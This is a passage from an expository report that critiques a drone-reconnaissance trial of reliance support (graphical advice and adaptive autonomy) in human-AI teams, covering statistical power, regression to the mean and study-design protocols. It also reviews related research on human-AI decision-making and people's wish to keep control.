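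A learned rule can also become outdated. Someone who was good at spotting camouflaged tanks in the morning may miss them after several hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) concerns experts whose performance changes, and other recent work models fatigue directly. A running record like the drone system's adjusts to such changes but ignores differences between cases, while a rule trained once accounts for those differences but doesn't adjust. A builder could combine the two, using past cases to predict whether the person or the system is better on each type of area and recent results to update that prediction.

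Learning to defer gives each decision to either the person or the machine. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) instead proposes a system that chooses what the person sees but always leaves the decision to them. The paper describes an earlier example by Noti and Chen, in which people first estimated risk in pretrial cases. The system then showed them an algorithm's score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than their estimate. In a large experiment, this improved people's estimates compared with always showing the score. The system still had to predict who was more likely to be right, but the person kept the decision even when that prediction was wrong.

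## Testing whether the team performs better

The drone trial tested graphical advice and adaptive autonomy on the same people, and neither made a statistically significant difference to their scores. But the trial was too small to show that they don't work, and the published accounts leave out figures that would help explain the result.

### How the trial ran

Eighteen paid volunteers, with an average age of 23, worked in nine pairs. Everyone went through three conditions: no support, graphical advice and adaptive autonomy. Each condition lasted ten minutes and covered 98 areas. "No support" means no reliance support, so participants in this condition still saw the answers of their teammate and the aid.

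Instructions, forms and practice took 55 of the 110 minutes. Participants first had to classify at least six of eight test areas correctly or take a second test.

Each session became harder after 50 areas:

| | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of objects per area | 3 | 6.5 |
| Average number of object types per area | 1.66 | 2.5 |
| Camouflage | No | Yes |
| Aid's reliability | 75%, then 85% | 65%, then 75% |

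The aid was therefore right 80% of the time on average in the easy part and 70% in the hard part. Van Maanen and colleagues lowered its reliability along with the participants' so that the best adviser would not be obvious.

Three pairs worked first with no support, then with graphical advice, then with adaptive autonomy. Three others followed the same cycle starting with graphical advice, and three starting with adaptive autonomy. Each condition therefore came first, second and third equally often, which spreads the effects of practice and fatigue across the conditions. However, unless a condition came first, it always followed the same one. Adaptive autonomy followed graphical advice, so any habits participants picked up from the arrows could affect their scores under adaptive autonomy.

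### What the score measures

The score counts "help" as 0, "leave alone" as 0.5 and "attack" as 1. The penalty for an area is the distance between the final decision and the correct answer, and a missing decision costs 1. The score is then:

score = 1 − average penalty

Suppose a participant gets 78 areas right, makes 16 one-step errors, such as leaving alone an area that needed help, and makes four two-step errors, such as attacking an area that needed help. The penalties total 16 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 12, so the score is 1 − 12/98 = 0.88. Van Maanen and colleagues call this score team performance because the final decision draws on several advisers and sometimes on the system's choice, but each participant is scored separately.

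A score of 0.87 could mean that as few as 74% of the decisions were right, if every error was one step, or as many as 87%, if every error cost a full point. Support could therefore raise the score by making serious errors milder, without producing more correct answers.

The score also rewards caution, although participants were told to get as many areas right as possible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 45% chance that an area should be attacked, a 30% chance that it should be left alone and a 25% chance that it needs help. To be right as often as possible, they should choose "attack", but its expected penalty is 0.40, compared with 0.35 for "leave alone".

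Missed reliance decisions could affect the score as much as the support itself, because missing two more in a session lowers the score by 0.02. The chapter does not report how many decisions participants missed, or how many of the missed decisions adaptive autonomy filled in.

### The results and how they were reported

| Condition | Mean score | Standard deviation | Difference from no support |
|---|---|---|---|
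| No support | 0.8721 | 0.0679 | |
| Graphical advice | 0.8941 | 0.0450 | +0.0220 |
| Adaptive autonomy | 0.8695 | 0.0534 | −0.0026 |

The difference for graphical advice amounts to about four fewer one-step errors over 98 areas. Van Maanen and colleagues tested the three means with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the differences between conditions with the ordinary variation in people's scores. If the conditions made no difference, a result at least this large would occur about 15% of the time (F(2, 24) = 2.02, p = .15).

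The mean score was slightly lower with adaptive autonomy than without support, so the chapter is wrong that scores were somewhat higher in both support conditions.

The number of people in the analysis is also unclear. With three conditions and n people, the second number in brackets after F should be 2 × (n − 1), which is 34 for 18 people. The reported 24 corresponds to 13 people. Elsewhere in the chapter, the p-values of two regressions fit 14 people and would be much smaller with 18. The chapter does not mention leaving anyone out. Leaving people out because of computer faults may be harmless, but leaving them out because they struggled with one of the supports would bias the comparison.

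Treating each person as a separate case is also a problem. The two members of each pair watched the same footage, received the same answers from the aid and saw each other's answers, so their scores are probably related. The trial had only nine independent pairs.

The thesis abstract states that the differences in team performance were not significant. The abstract of the 2011 conference paper by van Maanen and colleagues gives no figures and says that the evaluation "obtained promising results". This may refer to the finding that weaker participants gained more, but someone who reads only this abstract would not learn that the main comparison found no significant improvement.

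### Why this is weak evidence of no effect

A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Here it depends on how much people's scores vary from one condition to another:

SD of the change = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions, and r is the correlation between people's scores in them. If r is 0.5, the change from no support to graphical advice has a standard deviation of 0.060. The observed gain of 0.022 is then 0.37 standard deviations. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the required number of people is roughly:

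n = (2.8 / 0.37)² ≈ 58

A small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation brings this to about 60 people.

The chapter does not report r, but the published means, standard deviations and F value imply an average r of about 0.5 if the analysis included all 18 people, and about 0.66 if it included 13. With the higher value, about 45 people would be enough. Either way, the trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting a gain of 0.022. It could reliably detect only gains of about 0.04 or more, and a gain of 0.04 would have removed a third of all penalties.

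The same figures give approximate 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well:

| Comparison | Observed difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical advice minus no support | +0.022 | −0.01 to +0.05 |
| Adaptive autonomy minus no support | −0.003 | −0.03 to +0.03 |
| Graphical advice minus adaptive autonomy | +0.025 | 0.00 to +0.05 |

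These intervals assume that the correlation is the same for each pair of conditions and that participants are independent. The participants worked in pairs, so the true intervals are probably wider.

The third comparison comes closest to significance, with an uncorrected p-value of about .05. It would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that advice worked better than takeover. A new trial would need roughly 25 to 35 people to test a difference of this size.

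Showing that support makes no meaningful difference would take more people than the trial had. If a builder considers any difference below 0.02 too small to matter, a trial would need nearly 80 people to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger difference in either direction. This assumes a correlation of 0.5 and no true difference.

A small trial can still detect a large effect. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* tested a system with eight naval officers in a realistic command-and-control simulation and reported an overall efficiency effect of 60%. That system changed how much of the work was automated, whereas the drone system could only choose among three finished answers. Eight participants may therefore be too few to test reliance support.

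### Possible reasons for the result

Van Maanen and colleagues suspected that the trust estimates were too inaccurate. The task design supports this, because the aid's reliability dropped from 85% to 65% when the hard part began. If the system used the Beta model without a discount factor, it would put prescriptive trust in the aid at 0.77 after 50 areas in which the aid was right 80% of the time. Ten areas later, the estimate would still be about 0.75, although the aid was now right only 65% of the time. A participant who noticed the drop and lowered their trust to 0.65 would have a trust gap of −0.10, and the system would indicate that they trusted the aid too little.

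They remain optimistic about takeover because in an earlier simulation by van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen, a machine was better than people at deciding when to rely on the aid. But always following the aid worked almost as well in that simulation, so the result does not show that better trust estimates would have made takeover work in the drone trial.

They also suspected that choosing an adviser was too easy. Participants and the system did choose about equally well, but both may often have chosen badly. In that case a better system might have helped, whereas no support could have helped much if both nearly always picked an adviser who was right. Researchers could use the recorded answers to distinguish between these explanations by counting how often at least one adviser was right when the final decision was wrong.

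Equal skill at choosing would explain why adaptive autonomy left the average score about the same, but not a gain from graphical advice, if there really was one. Such a gain would have required participants to follow the arrows more often when the arrows were right than when they were wrong.

The chapter also mentions the visual demands of the arrows and lower satisfaction with adaptive autonomy as possible causes. Testing any of these explanations requires knowing how often each system intervened and whether its interventions improved the answer.

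### Better than the person or better than the AI?

The trial also doesn't show whether the teams did better than the aid alone. The chapter reports how often the aid was right but not its score. If all its errors were off by one step, the aid alone would have scored about 0.875, slightly more than the average without support or with adaptive autonomy. If each of the three possible answers was correct equally often and the aid's errors were spread evenly over the wrong ones, it would have scored only about 0.83.

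Comparing teams with the better of the person and the AI, rather than with people alone, changes the conclusion in much of the research on people and AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports both comparisons using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation of the scores and corrects for small samples. Across 370 results, teams did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better (g = −0.23).

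The team beat both its members when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

They illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

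| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If reliance support in the hotel task raised the team's accuracy from 69% without support to 72%, the team would be 17 percentage points more accurate than people alone but still one point less accurate than the AI alone. Reporting only the 17-point difference would make it seem that the support had produced an improvement that came mostly from the AI.

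Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI alone. Without outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant.

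AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers for this update. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check rather than a formal reliability test. A second AI system agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers. The results broadly match those of the 2024 analysis, which used different studies, so the general pattern probably does not depend on a few extraction errors.

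The averages are a poor guide to how any particular team will perform, because results varied greatly between experiments. They also do not establish which designs work. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference to the team's results. In the 2026 analysis, teams whose AI gave explanations outperformed people alone by a larger margin, and teams that divided the work between person and AI did better on both comparisons. But these comparisons are between experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants, so a builder still has to test the support on the intended task.

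### A protocol for testing reliance support

A new trial could avoid most of the drone trial's problems at little extra cost:

1. **Set the smallest worthwhile gain first.** The gain seen in a small pilot is a poor basis for planning because it may be mostly chance. Halving the gain to be detected makes the required sample about four times as large, so detecting 0.011 instead of 0.022 would take roughly 230 people.
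2. **Allow for teams in the sample size.** If partners' gains have a correlation of 0.3, the 60 people become 60 × 1.3 = 78, or 39 pairs. More areas per person also help, as long as people don't tire, because 98 areas leave a good deal of chance in each score.
3. **Include all the baselines.** Score the person's first answers, the aid alone, the better fixed rule and the team without reliance support on the same cases. First answers may underestimate what people can do alone, since they know they can still change them, so a separate session without the aid is better.
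4. **Balance orders and cases.** Use all six orders of the three conditions equally often. Give each condition a different set of equally difficult areas and rotate the sets between pairs.
5. **Match the score to the work.** Report correct answers, each kind of error, missed decisions and time separately, and tell participants how they will be scored. The drone score gives attacking an area that needed help the same penalty as helping one that should have been attacked, which few commanders would accept. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measures that include the expected costs of different errors, because preventing a few very costly ones can justify involving a person even if average accuracy drops.
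6. **Log every intervention.** Record the trust estimates, what the system did, which adviser the person chose and whether the final answer changed. Van Maanen, Lucassen and van Dongen, in *Adaptive Attention Allocation Support*, deliberately varied how readily a naval support system stepped in, because earlier evidence suggested that its benefits depended heavily on this.
7. **Report everyone left out.** Give the reason for each exclusion, and show the results with and without those people.

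Researchers should separately score the cases that the system takes over, because the overall average mixes the system's decisions with the person's. They can do this by asking participants to choose an adviser for every area, including those the system will decide. Participants should not learn who decides until they have chosen, or they may put less effort into choices that don't count.

Suppose the system takes over from the person in 400 areas, and their choices are either both right or both wrong in 340 of them. In the other 60, the system is right 36 times and the person 24 times, so the takeovers added 12 correct answers. But if the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so researchers would need more cases where only one of them is right before concluding that takeover helps. The true uncertainty is greater, because many of these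 cases come from the same people.

Arrows are harder to evaluate because nobody can see what a person would have chosen without one. Comparing scores before and after an arrow is misleading because arrows often appear after an adviser has had a run of unlucky errors, and its results would probably improve anyway. A better method is to withhold a random half of the arrows, record when they would have appeared, and compare the next decisions in the two halves. This shows the arrows' short-term effect. Their effect on trust could last into moments when the system withholds them, so measuring that lasting effect still requires whole sessions with and without support.

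## Finding out who benefits

Support that makes no difference on average may still help some people and hinder others. In the drone trial, participants who scored lower without support gained more from both graphical advice and adaptive autonomy. This was the trial's only significant finding about performance. If the effect is real, designers could reserve support for weaker operators, but the same pattern can arise even when support doesn't help weaker operators more than others.

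### The claim and the reasoning behind it

Van Maanen and colleagues used each participant's score in the no-support condition as the measure of competence. They then tested how well it predicted the change in score between conditions:

| Change in score | β | p |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical advice minus no support | −.76 | .002 |
| Adaptive autonomy minus no support | −.74 | .003 |
| Adaptive autonomy minus graphical advice | −.13 | .65 |

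With a single predictor, β is the correlation. A value of −1 would mean that the gain rises in exact proportion as the no-support score falls, and a value of 0 would mean that the two have no linear relation.

Van Maanen and colleagues had predicted this result for two reasons. Competent people have more attention to spare for judging their advisers, so they need less help and take less notice of it. Their trust is also better calibrated, so the system intervenes less often. The researchers expected competence to matter less under adaptive autonomy, because people cannot ignore the system when it takes over.

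The second reason remains untested without a record of how often the system intervened. The first could also work in reverse, since people need spare attention to read an arrow. The measure of competence is also broad because it is based on final decisions, so a low score may come from miscounting tanks, choosing the wrong adviser or failing to choose one in time.

### Why a low first score predicts a gain

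Suppose two equally skilled participants would both average 0.87 over many sessions. In the no-support session, one is lucky and scores 0.91, while the other is unlucky and scores 0.83. Even if the support does nothing, both can expect to score 0.87 in the next session, so the apparently weak participant would gain 0.04 and the apparently strong one would lose 0.04. This is regression to the mean, and it affects the analysis because the no-support score is both the predictor and part of the gain. Any luck that raises the predictor therefore lowers the gain, and vice versa.

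In *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory Effects...*, a paper on brain stimulation, Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) show how large the effect can be. They generated two unrelated random scores for each of 50 imaginary people. The first score correlated at −.67 with the change between the two, which looks like a strong and highly significant finding. Splitting the group at the median was also misleading, because the lower half appeared to improve significantly and the upper half appeared to get worse.

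Medical researchers have made the same mistake. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood-pressure drugs seemed to show that the drugs worked best in patients with the highest pressure, but this pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses.

For the drone trial, the correlation between the no-support score and the gain from graphical advice is:

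(r × sG − sN) / √(sG² + sN² − 2 × r × sG × sN)

Here sN is the standard deviation of scores without support (0.0679), sG is the standard deviation with graphical advice (0.0450), and r is again the unreported correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. If r is 0.5, the top of the fraction is −0.0454 and the bottom is 0.0598, which gives −.76, the published value.

That value could therefore arise even if support did not help weak performers more than others. For example, support might raise everyone's expected score by the same 0.022, while luck affects scores more without support. The value of r is an assumption, but any r from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a correlation of about −.75 or −.76, and with these standard deviations no r can give one weaker than −.75.

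This doesn't show that the benefit was absent, because the formula also holds when people really did benefit differently. The spread of the scores is a better clue. If weak performers gain more than strong ones, scores move closer together, and in the trial the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.0679 to 0.0450. With equal spreads and an r of 0.5, the formula would give −.50, so the published −.76 should be compared with −.50 instead of zero.

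Lega and colleagues recommend Oldham's method, which tests whether the spread of scores has changed by correlating the gain with the average of the two scores. With an r of 0.5, the published figures give a correlation of about −.44 for graphical advice. The p-value is about .07 if the analysis included all 18 participants and .12 if it included 14, the number that fits the published regressions. For adaptive autonomy, the correlation is about −.27, with a p-value of about .3. There is weak evidence that graphical advice helped weaker participants more, and hardly any that adaptive autonomy did.

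Even the hint has other explanations. One or two people who missed many decisions in the no-support session could have widened the spread of its scores considerably, because participants lost a full point for each missed decision. Strong participants also had less room to improve, since someone one standard deviation above the average scored 0.94 without support and could gain at most 0.06.

Comparing the two supports avoids the overlap, because the difference between them doesn't include the no-support score. This comparison shows no effect of competence (β = −.13), so it gives no evidence that competence matters less under adaptive autonomy. But with 14 people, the 95% interval runs from about −.62 to +.43. The comparison also can't show whether weak performers gained from support in general, because β would be zero if both supports helped them equally.

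Taken at face value, the result implies that adaptive autonomy lowered strong participants' scores. Average scores hardly changed, so if the weaker participants gained, the stronger ones must have lost. A participant one standard deviation above average would have lost roughly 0.05.

A real gain among weak participants would not prove that they needed reliance support either. Someone one standard deviation below the average scored 0.80 without that support, while the aid alone would probably have scored between 0.83 and 0.875. That participant could have gained 0.03 to 0.07 by always following the aid. The estimated gain from graphical advice for them is about 0.07.

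### The baseline that nobody used

The researchers could have measured competence independently by using the extra no-support session that they used to fit the trust models. Being lucky in that session would not have made someone more likely to be lucky in the no-support condition, so the same luck would not have affected both the predictor and the gain.

The extra session could also have shown how much of a no-support score is luck. Lega and colleagues describe a correction by Blomqvist that uses this information:

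corrected slope = (observed slope + k) / (1 − k)

The observed slope is the change in gain for each point of no-support score, and k is the share of the variance in no-support scores that comes from chance. With an r of 0.5, the observed slope for graphical advice is −0.67, so someone who scored 0.10 lower without support gained 0.067 more. The corrected slope depends heavily on k:

| Share of variance due to chance | Corrected slope |
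|---|---|
| 10% | −0.63 |
| 25% | −0.56 |
| 50% | −0.34 |
| 67% | 0 |

Chance errors on individual areas would account for roughly 10% to 25% of the variance, depending on how serious the errors were. The rest of k depends on how much a person's performance varies between sessions because of tiredness, distraction or practice. Comparing scores from the two no-support sessions would have shown this variation directly. If those scores correlated at only about 0.33, regression to the mean would explain the whole slope, but at 0.75 or more it would explain less than half.

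### Task difficulty

Van Maanen and colleagues expected both supports to help more in the hard part of each session, when people had less attention to spare and the system should have intervened more. They found no significant difference (F(2, 52) = 0.67, p = .52).

The trial was not a good test of this prediction. The hard part always came second, so its effects are mixed up with those of fatigue and practice. The aid also became less reliable at the same point, which left the system with an outdated record. The analysis also seems to have wasted information. The number 52 fits 14 people if the researchers treated each person's easy and hard halves as the work of two different people, which would lose the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

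Other research suggests that task difficulty may affect how much reliance support helps. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites four studies that link harder tasks to stronger over-reliance. Reliance support would then have more errors to correct on harder tasks, but its success would depend on its own estimates remaining accurate.

### A companion experiment on attention

Van Maanen, Lucassen and van Dongen also looked for effects of competence in their naval experiment, which tested support for attention. Forty students, 38 of whom entered the analysis, watched 24 ships and aircraft on a screen and had to keep the five most threatening ones marked. They judged threat by speed, heading, distance and whether the contact was in a sea lane. Everyone worked for ten minutes in each of four conditions:

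- **No support.**
- **Fixed support** highlighted the five contacts that the system considered most threatening.
- **Liberal adaptive support** highlighted the two marked contacts that seemed least threatening and the three unmarked ones that seemed most threatening, as candidates for a change.
- **Conservative adaptive support** highlighted the same candidates, but only those that the person did not seem to be watching, according to a model of their attention.

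The researchers built errors into the system's ranking, so on average half of its top five were wrong. Fixed support still raised the average score to 89.2, from 87.6 with no support, perhaps because the wrong contacts ranked only slightly below the right ones and reduced the score only a little. Average scores with the adaptive versions were 87.3 and 87.2, significantly lower than with fixed support and about the same as with no support.

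To study competence, the researchers split the participants at the median of their no-support scores. They then compared only the three kinds of support, leaving the no-support score out of the outcome, so regression to the mean affected all three in the same way. The test is therefore sound, although the split resembles the method that Lega and colleagues warn against. The result gives no sign that weaker operators did better with one kind of support than with another (F(2, 72) = 0.22, p = .80). Like the comparison between the two supports in the drone trial, this test can't show whether weaker operators did better with support than without it.

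If the researchers had correlated no-support scores with gains, as in the drone trial, they would have found a correlation of −.85 or stronger. It must be at least that strong, whatever the value of r, because the standard deviation was 3.27 without support and 1.73 with liberal support. The researchers could then have reported that weak operators benefited greatly from the system, even though it did not improve the average score.

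Some of this pattern may be real. If r is 0.5, Oldham's method gives about −.6, far too strong to be chance in a group of 38. The highlights may have drawn everyone towards similar choices, which would help weak operators and hurt strong ones. Or people's performance may have been more erratic without support. A second no-support session would help distinguish these explanations.

Strong performers trusted the conservative support more than weak performers did, but there was no such difference for the other two kinds. The overall test for trust only just reached significance (p = .048), and it was one of four tests, for performance, trust, understandability and responsibility. If competence had no effect on any of these measures, the chance of at least one significant result would be up to 19%. Higher trust among strong performers is also no evidence that they benefited, since their performance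 showed no corresponding advantage.

### Skill and experience in radiology

A much larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), shows how a proper analysis can change the answer. It examined 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. When the researchers calculated unassisted skill and the benefit of AI from the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more. For each extra point of unassisted error on a 0-to-100 scale, the apparent benefit rose by 0.36 points.

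Yu and colleagues then used one set of cases to measure skill and a different set to measure the benefit. The relationship between the two was no longer significant, and they call the first result "hallucinated". Three individual findings still showed a link before correction for multiple tests, but none did afterwards. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who benefited either.

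The AI's accuracy on the case mattered far more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the correct probability, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors grew by almost 17. For someone designing support, a sign that the AI is wrong about a particular X-ray would be more useful than knowing how good the radiologist usually is.

Reviews of medical AI often find that beginners gain most. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) reports the largest improvements among trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found similar evidence in several studies, though many of its subgroups contained only one reader. Regression to the mean is less of a threat to these results, because luck in the test does not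 affect how many years someone has worked.

The findings can be reconciled because all of Yu's participants were radiologists, whereas the fracture studies included people with much less training in reading images. AI may narrow the gap between a junior doctor and a specialist without helping the weaker of two specialists more than the stronger.

### Habits and self-knowledge

Skill may be the wrong trait for predicting who benefits from reliance support, because the support corrects a person's choice between relying on themselves and relying on the aid. A skilled performer who ignores a good aid may gain much more than a weak performer who already follows it and so has little to correct. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites evidence that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. An arrow signaling "rely less on yourself" could help such people, whatever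 their skill.

Over-reliance also varies between people, and a system can detect it quickly. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, asked people to prescribe medicines for imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles under time pressure. Early in the task, they included two questions with deliberately wrong AI advice. People's answers to these two questions predicted with over 90% accuracy whether they would be in the more over-reliant half of the group on later questions.

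In a second experiment, the system adapted its help after the two probes. Over-reliers, for instance, should not see a recommendation when the AI is uncertain, while people who check the advice can still benefit from seeing it. Over-reliers given this personalised help were more accurate than those given standard policies. The other participants did about equally well under every policy.

This design avoids the drone trial's problem. The researchers identified over-reliers from separate probe questions, then compared over-reliers with one another under different policies. Any luck in the probe answers would have affected all the policies alike.

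Probes are harder to use in real work because nobody should give a doctor or drone operator false advice about a live case. A builder could put them into training sessions or use old cases with known outcomes. However, Swaroop and colleagues expect over-reliance to depend on the task and perhaps on the day, so a result from training may not hold for other tasks or days. Personality questionnaires are a poor substitute. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), which used a similar setting, found that people's over-reliance stayed stable throughout the study but correlated only marginally with their personality traits. The later study did find that over-reliers enjoyed thinking less and reported putting less effort into the task.

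A system can also learn which kind of support suits each person by observing results, without classifying people first. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a tool that tries different kinds of support and favours those that work. In simulations, the researchers identified the profiles of expertise for which a personal policy beats one chosen for everybody. These profiles can help a builder decide whether to personalise support, since learning a personal policy takes time and people may receive unhelpful support in the meantime.

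### A sound analysis plan

A trial that aims to find out who benefits should plan for this from the start:

1. **Name the trait in advance.** Choose one or two, such as skill at the task or the tendency to over-rely, and state which way each should change the benefit. Testing a dozen traits afterwards will probably produce a significant result by chance.
2. **Measure the trait separately.** Use a no-support session that plays no part in calculating the gain. Splitting one session into odd and even cases removes the luck of individual cases, but someone who is tired that day will do badly in both halves.
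3. **Include a second no-support session for the gain.** Subtract its score from the supported score, and test whether the first session predicts the difference. Balance the order of the second session and the supported ones. Chance variation in the first session makes the slope too shallow, which can be corrected by dividing the slope by the correlation between the two no-support sessions.
4. **Run the analysis on sessions without support.** Treat the first no-support session as "before" and the second as "after", and apply the drone trial's method. Any link between the first score and the "gain" is an artefact, and its size shows how much the method can produce when there is no support at all.
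5. **Recruit enough people.** With 14 independent participants, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .69 or stronger. Detecting a correlation of .3 takes about 85, and more if they work in pairs.
6. **Check the result with another method.** Oldham's method can mislead if support changes how erratic people's scores are. Blomqvist's needs a good estimate of chance variation, and it does not correct for people responding differently to the support for reasons unrelated to their skill. Lega and colleagues suggest using both when it is unclear which problem applies. Predicting the supported score instead of the gain is no solution, because, as *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows with recovery scores, the two analyses describe the same relationship.
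7. **Report gains and losses at each level.** Estimate the effect for weak, average and strong performers, with its uncertainty, and compare each group's supported score with what it would get from the better fixed rule. A builder can then give weak performers the simple instruction if it works as well, and leave strong performers alone if support makes them worse.

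## Satisfaction and resistance to machine autonomy

Participants in the drone trial were less satisfied with adaptive autonomy than with graphical advice. After using each kind of support, they rated it from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("fantastic"). The median rating was 3 for graphical advice and 2 for adaptive autonomy, a significant difference (Z = 2.24, p = .02). Van Maanen and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to resist giving up their autonomy, and with it the responsibility for the outcome, especially to a machine.

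### What the ratings can show

The difference could come from as few as five people. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which excludes anyone who gave both supports the same rating. The test gives exactly the published Z if five people rated graphical advice one point higher and everyone else rated the two equally. The real number may have been larger, but with only five differing ratings, the exact p-value would be .06.

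Participants did not rate the session without support, so it is unclear whether takeovers made the task less enjoyable or arrows made it more so. The researchers didn't ask for reasons either. Participants saw a tick or a cross after every area, and average scores were slightly lower with adaptive autonomy, so they may have disliked their results more than the loss of control. Twelve of the 18 used adaptive autonomy immediately after graphical advice, so they may have rated it by comparison. The ratings also reflect a first impression, formed over ten minutes when the system's trust estimates were least reliable.

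Van Maanen and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied participants may have put less effort into the task and so scored lower. They did not test this, although their recordings would allow it. Every participant classified each area before the system could take over, so if participants tried less hard under adaptive autonomy, their first answers should be less accurate or missing more often. Even then, dissatisfaction might not be the cause, because people whose choices often don't count may reasonably put in less effort even if they like the system. The suggestion would be more convincing if the least satisfied participants also showed the largest drop in effort.

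They also call for research into how to remove people's reasons for not tolerating machine autonomy. Researchers would need to know what those reasons are, and some may be good.

### The wish to decide for oneself

People may value making a decision even when someone else would make it better. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) measured how much money people would give up to choose for themselves. The 50 participants chose between pairs of coloured shapes. In one block of trials a right choice won £10, and in another a wrong choice lost £10. There was no rule to discover, so everybody was right half the time, and a choice in the winning block was worth £5 on average.

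After 120 practice trials, participants could delegate each choice to an algorithm. They were shown its accuracy and its fee, which they paid only if it chose correctly. Delegating to an algorithm with 80% accuracy and a £1 fee would have earned an average of 0.8 × £9 = £7.20, which is £2.20 more than choosing alone.

On average, participants were equally willing to choose for themselves or delegate only when the algorithm was worth £8.15. They delegated in about 29% of trials, although delegating was the better option in half of them. They kept the choice in 47% of the trials where they should have delegated, but delegated in only 5% of those where they should have kept it. The pattern was almost the same when they stood to lose money, although one might expect people to delegate unpleasant choices to avoid regretting them.

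Overconfidence explains only part of why participants kept control. They thought they were right 57% of the time. Even after allowing for each person's own estimate, they gave up an average of £2.50 per choice to stay in control in the winning block and £3.53 in the losing one. These amounts varied widely between people, with standard deviations of £3.18 and £6.81 respectively. Participants also judged quite accurately how well they were delegating, which suggests they knew that control was costing them money.

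The experiment is unusually good at isolating the wish to choose, because the task required no skill and participants saw no outcomes while delegating. But it does not show a dislike of machines, since nobody could delegate to a person. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Owens and colleagues in which people could bet on their own quiz answers or a partner's. Based on their own estimates of who would be right, participants should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. Fehr and colleagues found a similar reluctance to delegate to other people and explained it mainly by a dislike of being overruled.

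People also seem to want influence when they work with an AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration: Trade-offs Between Performance and Preferences* (2025), a study of 287 people, participants preferred AI teammates that deferred to them and let them contribute meaningfully. They also seemed to prefer teammates whose abilities were similar to their own.

A test in the drone task could examine takeovers that don't change which adviser is chosen. Participants would name an adviser before learning who decides, so that researchers could identify the cases in which the system chose the same one. Participants would have reason to mind these takeovers if they wanted to make the decision themselves, but not if they only wanted good answers.

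### Blame without control

Van Maanen and colleagues assumed that a takeover removes responsibility along with control. In the trial, participants may have lost control but kept responsibility, since the system's decisions counted towards their scores and each wrong one put a red cross on their maps. A doctor or officer who must answer for a machine's choice is in a similar position, with far more at stake.

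There is little direct evidence, because the trial did not ask participants how responsible they felt. In the pattern-learning experiment, felt responsibility helped explain how much students relied on the aid, but no system overruled them. Responsibility could also reduce resistance to autonomy. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that delegation may itself have value when people don't want to be responsible for what happens, so an operator who dreads attacking the wrong area might be glad to let the system choose.

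Researchers could separate the effects of blame and loss of control by changing the scoring. In one session, the system's errors would count against the participant, and in another they would go on a separate score for the system. The takeovers would be identical in both. Participants' ratings should be higher with the separate score if they resent being blamed for the system's errors, but about the same if they mainly want to make the decisions themselves.

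### Takeovers that are wrong or too frequent

Participants may have judged the system correctly. Takeovers could have been frequent, and there was no evidence that the system chose advisers better than participants did. Even if its good and bad choices cancelled out in the score, participants still saw it discard correct answers they had chosen.

Even harmless takeovers can be a nuisance if there are enough of them, because of the repeated checking and confirming they require.

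Researchers could test whether errors or interruptions matter more by varying them independently. Some participants would get a system that takes over often and others one that seldom does. In each group, the system would choose well for half the participants and badly for the other half. If people object to bad decisions, they should accept frequent takeovers by a system that chooses well. If they object to interruptions, those takeovers should annoy them almost as much as frequent takeovers by a system that chooses badly. Researchers could get a first indication from the existing logs by relating each participant's rating to the number of takeovers and the number of right answers those takeovers replaced.

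### Not knowing what the machine is doing

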